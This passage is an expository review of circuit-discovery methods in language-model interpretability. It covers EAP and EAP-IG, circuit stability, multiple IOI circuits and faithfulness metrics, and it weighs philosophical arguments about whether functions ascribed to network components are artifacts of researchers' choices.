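Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. If five blends give activations of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change of −4 gives −1.6, which is much closer to the true effect.

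EAP also restricts the choice of metric. The KL divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero on an unaltered clean run, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would score every edge at zero. EAP-IG avoids this because it uses blended prompts. Researchers who choose plain EAP for its speed therefore cannot use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC on most tasks.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on the Python task. Yet EAP agreed with the handmade circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which they call surprising. This is another reason not to treat agreement with a published circuit as a measure of causal accuracy.

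Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond to a patch. They add a correction for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ × (change in activation)² × rate of change of the gradient

If the correction to an estimate of a component's effect is large compared with the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. Researchers can therefore screen every component with little compute and correct only the unreliable estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

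Better estimates make the search more accurate but no less dependent on the researcher's choices, because even a perfect estimate would equal the patching score for only one metric and one corrupted prompt. The researcher must also choose an estimation method, and in Li and Subramani's experiments, two such methods gave quite different circuits for the same task.

### Overlap and faithfulness

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares circuits by their behavior as well as their components. Its faithfulness score is 0% if the circuit performs no better than the model does on corrupted prompts and 100% if it matches the model's performance on clean prompts. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the handmade IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51%.

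A few missing edges can cause such a failure. EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, probably because the smaller circuits lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. An overlap score gives that edge the same weight as any other, although much of the computation depends on it.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on tasks other than the ones they were found for. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (such as "gems" for diamonds) had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. This kind of overlap score is the same in both directions, so it could not predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were still strongly correlated, at 0.86,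 largely because circuits that share almost no components rarely work on each other's tasks.

The faithfulness results also depend on the metric. On IOI, EAP-IG circuits leveled off at about 0.6 when the search used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. The gap did not appear when EAP-IG used the KL divergence.

### Repeating the search

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, a new sample of prompts should lead to much the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each sample. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561.

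The instability starts with the patching effects, which vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit from one sample of prompts to the next.

The index varied widely across models and tasks. For IOI, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in the basic Llama model. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, it was 1.00, but the circuits consisted of a single edge under nearly every setting. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This is a demanding standard for small circuits, because two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of 6/8, or 0.75.

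Changing the method's settings had a greater effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one EAP-IG search for a greater-than circuit averaged the edge scores over prompts and used mean ablation, while another took the median score and used corrupted activations. The resulting circuits, of 28 and 10 edges, shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so their performance offers little reason to prefer either.

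The IOI results for this model are weaker evidence, because unstable circuits are less troubling when none of them reproduces the behavior. Two circuits had an index of 0.071, but each disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts.

In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, which suggests that the search is not arbitrary. The edge from MLP block 10 to the output appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but few others appeared nearly as often, and only 94 edges appeared in at least 30%. The settings mostly determine which edges a search selects from a small set, and nearly every search finds a much smaller group within it.

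Wu and colleagues attribute some of the variation between samples to EAP-IG giving every blend of the two prompts equal weight, although an activation may change a lot between some blends and hardly at all between others. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's across four samples of 1,000 prompts and were about as faithful.

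More accurate calculation cannot remove differences that come from the prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe the circuits that EAP and EAP-IG produce as highly stable across samples. Their library can score whole components instead of edges, which may explain some of the disagreement. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

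### A benchmark with fixed choices

The MIB benchmark fixes both the metric and the corrupted prompts so researchers can compare discovery methods under the same conditions. As the metric, Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference between the correct answers to the clean and corrupted prompts. They acknowledge that both choices help define the task. For instance, if the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random new name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over that name.

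MIB also tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, instead of at a single threshold. It plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two scores from the curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that match the model. A circuit with 130% of the model's logit difference, perhaps because it omits negative heads, raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second. Researchers had often used "faithfulness" for both task performance and similarity to the model.

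Exact patching of edges had a matching score of 0.02 (0 is best) for IOI in GPT-2 small, and EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03. In the newer Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49, EAP 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02, so both approximations did better than the method they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests edges one at a time, and those results can poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

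These rankings may not hold in other settings. Seth and colleagues note that changing only the ablation method can reverse how discovery methods rank.

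## Several circuits for one task, and the scores that choose between them

Researchers who use the same metric, prompts and ablation method can still find different circuits, because more than one may pass the same test. Most search methods would not reveal this, because they average each edge's score over all the prompts and return one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods don't check whether the model handles every prompt in the same way. To find out how many circuits pass, researchers have listed every possible circuit in very small networks and run repeated searches in language models.

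### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations in interpretability research are identifiable. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it under the model's assumptions. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the field's tests.

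They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, including these two:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, the first formula computes A OR B, which is 1, while both halves of the second formula are 0. An explanation of the network should include which steps the network computes and which neurons compute them.

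The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every subset of its neurons and connections. They ran each subset on its own, with everything else deleted, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

A single neuron can fit more than one logic gate because the researcher decides which activations stand for 0 and which for 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if all activations above 0.3 stand for 1, and AND if only those above 0.7 do. Both interpretations remain possible if the researcher can also find gates that fit the later neurons.

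Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' steps to neurons.

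The count of 85 circuits overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because adding an unneeded connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But this double counting does not explain why the same neuron fits conflicting gates.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network then had less unused capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so the counts from single-task networks may not apply to them. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

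Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's output. It matters for a claim such as "this neuron computes OR", because a conflicting claim about the same neuron can pass the same tests. In Cummins's terms, the neuron has that function relative to one analysis, and the tests do not show that this analysis is better than the others.

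### Interchangeable neurons

Nobody can test every subset of a language model's parts, but a researcher can test every subset of a small group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered two-step questions, such as one whose first step leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and whose second leads from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which usually made the model favor "Simba" over "Scar".

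The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it, so no single neuron was necessary for the change. The neurons still contributed individually, because a subset's effect was roughly a scaled-down sum of its members' separate effects. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

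This small study shows which neurons can push a model toward a particular wrong answer, but the model may use other neurons to reach the right answer.

### Two IOI circuits with few shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for entire circuits that differ as much as possible. They required each circuit to do the task while every other edge in GPT-2 small carried zero. Their search method learns a mask, which is a decision to keep or drop each edge. It gives every edge a trainable score *l*, which the sigmoid function turns into a number between 0 and 1:

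σ(*l*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*))

The higher an edge's score, the more likely the mask is to keep that edge. Training adjusts all the edges' scores together without changing the model's parameters.

Once the first search has found a circuit R, the next search minimizes

loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

The fidelity term penalizes wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalizes keeping many edges. The completeness term penalizes a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The last term pushes successive searches apart:

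overlap = sum of σ(*l*) over the edges in R / number of edges in the model

The λs set how much weight each term gets. In a model with ten edges, suppose the first circuit uses edges 1 and 2. A candidate for the second circuit that gives each of those edges a σ of 0.9 has an overlap penalty of 0.18. Another candidate that relies on edges 5 and 6, and gives edges 1 and 2 a σ of only 0.1, has a penalty of 0.02. If the two are otherwise equally good, the candidate with less overlap scores better.

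For indirect object identification, this procedure found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both favored the correct name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 4.1%), about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

The penalty explains only part of the difference. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. Across 20 such searches, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, although each circuit contained almost 1,000.

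A lenient metric also lets more circuits qualify. Both IOI circuits only had to rank the correct name above the wrong one, by any margin. Chen and colleagues ran another mask-learning method with two losses. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the loss rewarded only the right answer and 34% when it was the KL divergence from the full model. Matching the model's entire output rules out many of the alternatives, though it may also force the search to keep edges that have little to do with choosing a name.

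The two main IOI circuits overlap more when compared as lists of components, at 64.2%. But each contains about 70% of all components, so two random lists of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. Membership in such a circuit is therefore weak evidence that a head has a function in the task. Li and Subramani reached a related conclusion from circuits for different tasks, arguing that whole heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate the mechanism of any one task.

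### Routes the intact model may not use

Chen and colleagues believe that both circuits are active whenever the model does the task, unlike backup heads, which mostly take over after damage. Alternatively, training the mask may have assembled a route that the intact model does not use. The search can choose from an enormous number of edge combinations, and it keeps one that gives right answers when all other edges are set to zero. Ordinary text never produces that condition. Conmy and colleagues had already found that some search methods could assemble a working circuit from a model with scrambled parameters.

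Removing each circuit from the model partly tests whether the other works independently. Without the first circuit, the model favored the correct name on 46.2% of prompts, which is about chance. If the second circuit were an independent route in the working model, accuracy should have stayed high, because 1,193 of its 1,289 edges were still in place. Both circuits may need the 96 edges they share, which would make them less separate than the overlap suggests. Alternatively, the second circuit may give the right answer only when the rest of the model is disabled. The low accuracy also results partly from the search, because the completeness term rewards circuits whose removal breaks the behavior.

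A much smaller circuit makes the alternative explanation more plausible. Chen and colleagues combined the results of many searches and found that three edges were enough for the model to favor the correct name on 86.7% of prompts. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

In the intact model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it suppresses "Mary". The three-edge circuit supplies the information that the head moves but leaves out the inputs that determine where it attends. Without those inputs, the head probably attends about equally to every word. If it still lowers the score of whatever it attends to, it will lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The circuit would then reach the right answer through a head that normally suppresses that answer.

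Chen and colleagues also tested whether any of the three edges was necessary. Removing one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The second result is hard to explain, because once head 10.7 can no longer write to the output directly, its edge from the first MLP block should affect the answer only through the few components that come after the head.

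ACDC, which does not train a mask, also returned different IOI circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them. These circuits agreed much more than those in the mask experiments, but the inclusion of most edges still depended on an arbitrary order.

The paper also supports its claim with a counting argument. A model with 20 edges has 184,756 possible circuits of ten edges. If a researcher could distinguish only 1,000 different effects on the output, many circuits would have to share the same effect. The number of circuits grows so quickly with the number of edges that some of these matching circuits will share few edges. The argument assumes that the effects of edges add together. It also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could differ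 from the full model. The theorem separately assumes that they match it.

The results from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are strong evidence that a high score does not pick out a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has several independent ways of choosing names. If a head belongs to one of these circuits, that shows what it can contribute when most of the model is disabled. To claim that it contributes the same thing in the intact model, a researcher would also have to show that it receives and sends similar signals there.

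### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also differ in their edges without differing in what they compute. Makou and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of difference in their study of common and rare words. Each prompt listed five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, and then repeated the first five. The model had to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, from a mixture of them. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

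The edges alone suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also somewhat bigger.

To see whether these differences affected performance, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved there and elsewhere:

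transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, adding a condition's own edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81%, whereas edges that helped only with rare words would have one near zero. Around 90% of the condition-specific edges appeared in only one of the three searches for their condition, so most seem to have been selected by chance.

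Failing to find specialized circuits is informative only if the method can detect them when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the rules relied on different parts of the model. Disabling most of the attention heads had to impair copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling most of the MLP blocks had to do the reverse. Six models passed this check.

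| | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, largest Pythia model | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Two rules, average of six models | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

In all six two-rule models, the same procedure detected that edges found for one rule did not help with the other, so it is unlikely to have missed a large difference between rare and common words. The comparison is less informative about subtle differences in a pretrained model, because the researchers built these small models to have two clearly separate mechanisms. A second experiment on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%.

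The usual test of a circuit keeps every outgoing edge of the selected components, which can hide that different sets of edges work equally well. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions reached only about 12% accuracy on their own, but Makou and colleagues measured an 85-point rise when they used this test. The circuit also needed edges that appeared in only some of the conditions, but a researcher who relied on the higher score would think the shared edges were almost enough. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions restored nearly all the accuracy in every model except the smallest.

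The shared edges disproportionately involved heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word the model should copy. In the largest model, all 25 such heads had edges that appeared in every condition. This is good evidence that these heads take part in copying, regardless of how common the words are. An edge that appears in only some circuits lacks comparable support, even if removing it damages a circuit that contains it.

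Makou and colleagues are more cautious than Chen and colleagues about what the alternative circuits reveal. A model may contain several independent routes to the answer, or it may contain a single computation with many replaceable edges, and each search keeps a different subset of them. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

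### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When researchers have several circuits for one task, they usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that circuit is also the one that best reproduces the model's behavior. They compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit has an advantage.

Each circuit received two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. Its faithfulness score was higher when its KL divergence from the full model was smaller. Its behavioral score was the share of prompts on which it gave the same answer as the full model or, for the greater-than task, the share of answers that named a later year. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behavioral score.

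The two scores can disagree even on a single prompt. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but changes the answer to "John". A circuit that gives them 0.80 and 0.20 keeps the answer but has a KL divergence of 0.20. The first circuit therefore ranks higher by KL divergence, and the second ranks higher by the behavioral score. Some misranking thus comes from the difference between metrics and would occur even if nothing were wrong with the ablation.

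Geng and colleagues created altered circuits by swapping some of the edges or heads in published circuits for the same number of others. They then measured faithfulness with different replacement values for the rest of the model. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits for two tasks.

| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
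| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

For the greater-than task under zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit in a pair identified the one with the higher behavioral score slightly less often than chance. In the misranked pairs, the more faithful circuit's behavioral score was lower by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

However, the behavioral score itself comes from running circuits under resample ablation. The 53.4% figure therefore shows that zero and resample ablation rank these circuits very differently. Zero ablation is treated as wrong because resampling is the reference, and resampling might have appeared unreliable if the reference had been zero ablation. Geng and colleagues defend their choice by reporting that the published IOI circuit agrees with the model on 99% of prompts by this measure, and that replacing more of a circuit's parts generally lowers its score.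 They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

The researchers also compared circuits from four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. They computed both scores by resampling, so the scores could not disagree because of different ablation methods. Faithfulness ranked the behaviorally worse circuit higher in 13.2% of pairs from a mask-learning method, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Using the logit difference or the probability difference instead of the KL divergence gave similar rates overall.

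These errors made little practical difference, since the circuit with higher faithfulness had a behavioral score only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower on average, or about one or two prompts out of 100. When two circuits are this close, a different set of prompts can easily reverse their order. The result is a good reason not to choose between two circuits on a slight difference in faithfulness, but it does not show that choosing by faithfulness often means picking a bad circuit over a good one.

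Geng and colleagues suspected that replaced signals caused many of the wrong rankings. The components inside a circuit still receive those signals, or their effects, and one circuit may be disrupted less than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose behavior differed by at least half a percentage point and that were misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the edges outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 combinations of edges on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other set.

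In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough, where each group contained the excluded edges entering one component. This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit appears more faithful. However, the 96% figure partly reflects having 50 attempts per pair, and it would mean less if similar restorations reversed correct rankings just as easily. The researchers note that the restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

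Restoring a component outside the circuit could change which circuit scores higher. The component may supply information about the names, or it may only keep the inputs to other components within their usual range. The ranking changes in the same way in both cases, so a researcher has to examine what the component's signal carries to tell whether it has a function in choosing the name.

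## Whether function claims are artifacts of the chosen capacity

The published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) scores from below 0% to above 100% depending on how researchers test it, and two searches of GPT-2 small can return IOI circuits that share few edges. A skeptic could conclude that the functions are artifacts of the researchers' settings.

### The skeptical argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

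1. Whether a component counts as functional depends on the metric, the corrupted prompt, the ablation method and the set of prompts.
2. Researchers choose all four, and nothing in the network makes the choice for them.
3. Reasonable choices lead to different verdicts on the same component.
4. If reasonable choices lead to different verdicts, each verdict is an artifact of the choice and not a fact about the network.
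5. Therefore, claims that components have functions are artifacts.

This is a reconstruction from the results of several papers whose own conclusions are more modest. Miller and colleagues, for example, concluded only that a set of prompts does not by itself define an optimal circuit.

The experiments support the first three premises well, but the fourth is doubtful. The distance to Paris depends on where a traveler chooses to start, but the distance from Lyon is the same for everyone who measures it. Similarly, in the X-Proportion model, the edge that carries only positions matters under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Both results are true of the same network, whichever answer a researcher prefers.

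The skeptic is right that a claim such as "this edge belongs to the circuit" is incomplete until someone specifies how they tested the edge. But an incomplete claim is an artifact only if no completed version is true of the network. The fourth premise is more plausible when researchers test the same completed claim and still disagree, so it matters why their results differ.

### Why results disagree

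Some results differ because they concern different capacities. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small worse at favoring the right name on IOI prompts but better at predicting ordinary text. Describing the head as suppressing copying explains both results. Neither is an artifact, so this kind of difference doesn't support skepticism about function claims.

Other results differ because an intervention has disturbed the model. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts with random noise, head 0.10 seemed to harm performance, although it normally helps to signal the repeated name. If the noise stopped the head from working properly, as they suspect, the verdict "harmful" is an artifact. The skeptic is right about that verdict, but the example counts against the general conclusion, because an intervention can misrepresent a head's contribution only if the head contributes something in the undisturbed model.

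Redundancy better supports the skeptical view that function claims are artifacts. Chen, Jin and colleagues kept the task and the test fixed and still found two IOI circuits with few edges in common. The circuits differed because of a penalty on overlap and the starting points of the searches, neither of which is part of the capacity. A claim that one of them is the only IOI circuit, or that edges outside it have no function, would therefore be an artifact of the search. The weaker claim, that either set of edges favors the right name when all other edges carry zero, is still a fact about GPT-2 small.

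Further tests can reduce this kind of ambiguity without removing it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online post about a toy network, divides the network into a candidate circuit and its environment, meaning the rest of the network. It then swaps each between a clean and a corrupted run. Several circuits scored perfectly on the two measures of the circuit's own effect. Only one scored best on the two measures of the environment's effect, but versions of that circuit with the same nodes and different edges all tied. The tests therefore support claims about which nodes matter more strongly than claims about how those nodes connect.

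Sampling noise can also change whether a component counts as functional. Méloux and colleagues got different circuits when they resampled their prompts. This is ordinary measurement error. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.12, the cutoff is 0.10, and the effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 prompts, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.02, so about 16% of samples will wrongly exclude the edge. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.002 and almost none will. The edge's average effect is the same in both cases, which counts against the skeptic's view that function claims are artifacts. The cutoff is still a convention, but it affects only how researchers label the edge.

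A skeptic could reply that researchers often don't know which of these explanations applies. For instance, a head may score highly under zero ablation because it contributes to a broader capacity, such as outputting a name rather than another kind of word, or because the inserted zeros add misleading information that damages performance. Until someone separates the two effects, researchers can't tell whether the score correctly measures the head's part in the broader capacity or misstates its part in the original one. This is a good reason to doubt particular claims about function, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about function to find.

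### Interests and causes

If functions are relative to capacities, researchers might seem free to give any component any function they like. Cummins noticed this problem and wrote that every effect of a part contributes to some activity of the whole. For example, a beating heart prevents silence in the circulatory system, and having an appendix puts people at risk of appendicitis.

Cummins used these examples against theories that define a part's function as its contribution to some activity of the whole, because such theories have to explain which activities count. If only activities that are functions of the whole count, someone still has to explain what gives the whole its functions. He also rejected counting only the activities that help an organism survive. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, he argued, people would still say that their wings function to enable flight, because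 flight would still need explaining.

Cummins therefore lets whoever wants the explanation choose the capacity, but the part must really have the ability, and the ability must really help explain the capacity. Cummins wrote about organisms and artifacts, but his view applies naturally to networks too. Someone who asks how GPT-2 small gets some IOI prompts wrong may find that the negative name movers have a function in producing those errors. This sounds odd, but it does not contradict any claim about how the model gets other prompts right.

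Carl Craver takes the role of interests further in *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), a chapter in a book edited by Huneman. His view, which he calls perspectivalism, is that the world contains causes but no purposes, and that people's interests determine both the boundaries of a mechanism and the functions of its parts.

His main example is the NMDA receptor, a protein that lets calcium into a nerve cell when a chemical signal arrives while the cell is already active. Neuroscientists think this helps strengthen connections between cells, that the stronger connections help the brain form maps of space, and that animals use these maps to find their way. A researcher who wants to explain navigation traces this chain up to the behavior and selects the parts that contribute to it. Researchers who study addiction, chronic pain or Alzheimer's disease place the same receptor in other mechanisms.

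Craver does not consider every perspective equally good, since it is an empirical matter whether the system shows the behavior, whether a proposed part exists, and whether the part makes a difference. He counts a part as relevant if intervening on it changes the behavior and if stimulating or inhibiting the behavior changes what the part does. Activation patching tests the first condition. Comparing a head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts comes close to testing the second, although Craver discusses brains, not artificial networks.

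*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* connects Craver's work on mechanisms to artificial networks and objects to the assumption that every network has one true division into parts. The number of features that some extraction methods find in a model depends on the researchers' settings. Many researchers treat this as a failure to find the real features, but the paper suggests that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

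Dewhurst and Isaac (2020) argue in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* that if functions depend on a perspective, so does the arrangement of a mechanism into levels of parts within parts. They use the history of research on the heart to show how a function guides the search for parts. The ancient physician Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump, which led him to identify the role of its muscles.

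Dewhurst and Isaac do not apply their view to circuits. If it were applied there, the choice of capacity would help decide whether heads, neurons or learned features are the right parts. But the heart example also shows that some disagreements about function are more than differences in perspective. Galen was mistaken about the heart, because the wall does not filter blood.

### Causes and their alternatives

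The dependence on a corrupted prompt looks less suspicious on accounts of causation in which a causal claim always involves an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes several. The fullest is by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, whose definition Weber and De Bal quote. In his account, a causal claim has four parts, because it says that one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. For instance, driving at 60 miles per hour rather than 20 may cause a crash to be fatal rather than minor, while driving at 60 rather than 65 does not.

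A patching experiment fills all four places. In the landmark example, a component's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in", rather than on "The Colosseum is in", causes the model to favor "Paris" rather than "Rome". The corrupted prompt supplies the alternative cause, and the logit difference supplies the alternative outcome. Schaffer was writing about causation in general, so the parallel with patching is an inference from his definition and the design of the experiment. If it holds, the first premise of the skeptical argument applies to all causal claims, and a component that matters when the contrast is the Colosseum but not when it is an Italian translation is no more puzzling than the speeding car example.

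Defenders of the traditional view reject this account because they hold that whether one event caused another doesn't depend on the context of the question. The account also leaves out some of the researchers' choices, such as the cutoff for keeping an edge and the order in which an algorithm tests heads. It fits zero ablation poorly too, because the alternative there is a zero activation, which may not occur on any prompt.

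### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Even a true causal claim can suggest the wrong function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an early Atari game console and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

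Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording consider this grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary numbers, and a finding that one matters for a particular game is unlikely to generalize to other games.

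Each result in the study is a fact about the chip, because the game fails to start without the transistor in question. This is true even though the transistors that mattered depended on the game, which may seem to favor the skeptic. But it is a mistake to infer a transistor's role from such a result. On Cummins's account, a transistor can have a function relative to running Donkey Kong if an explanation of how the chip runs the game cites what the transistor does. The transistor may help add two numbers, which is useful for far more than Donkey Kong.

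Jonas and Kording think lesions would reveal more if the chip performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Running a game is a poor choice of capacity because it uses so many operations at once that a list of necessary parts explains little. Circuit researchers have an advantage because they can write prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice. But Jonas and Kording could recognize a misleading result because they had the engineers' plan of the chip, and circuit researchers have no equivalent plan for their models.

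The comparison with artificial networks has support beyond analogy. Jonas and Kording mention these networks as another system that scientists are trying to reverse engineer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also groups the IOI study with research on brain damage, as work on whether damaging a part affects one function and spares others.

### From an effect to a role

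*Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) describes how neuroscientists decide what a part of a brain circuit does. In one set of experiments, researchers activated cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, and mice froze in a place where they had never received a shock. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. Mace counts at least six proposed functions that fit the results. Two of them, storing a memory and keeping an index to memories stored in the cortex, are incompatible with each other.

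Researchers can't test every possible function, so they narrow the list based on earlier work, current controversies and their own interests. Mace considers this step partly arbitrary but unavoidable. They can then eliminate candidates by varying the experiment. Brian Bernier and colleagues found that mice could still recall a place where they had received shocks when the dentate gyrus was inactive, which seemed to rule out a role in retrieving memories. But if the mice had previously visited a similar, harmless place, inactivating the region made them freeze less where they had received the shocks. The researchers inferred that the region helps mice tell similar places apart.

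For this reason, Mace recommends varying experimental tasks more often. Mace leaves open whether current claims about function are warranted, but sees many reasons for optimism.

Mace writes about brains, but circuit researchers have made similar progress. When Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the IOI prompts, they found that the S-inhibition heads respond to more than the subject, and broadened the label. Path patching also lets circuit researchers hold the rest of a circuit fixed while they intervene on one attention head, which Mace says neuroscientists cannot do with part of a brain circuit.

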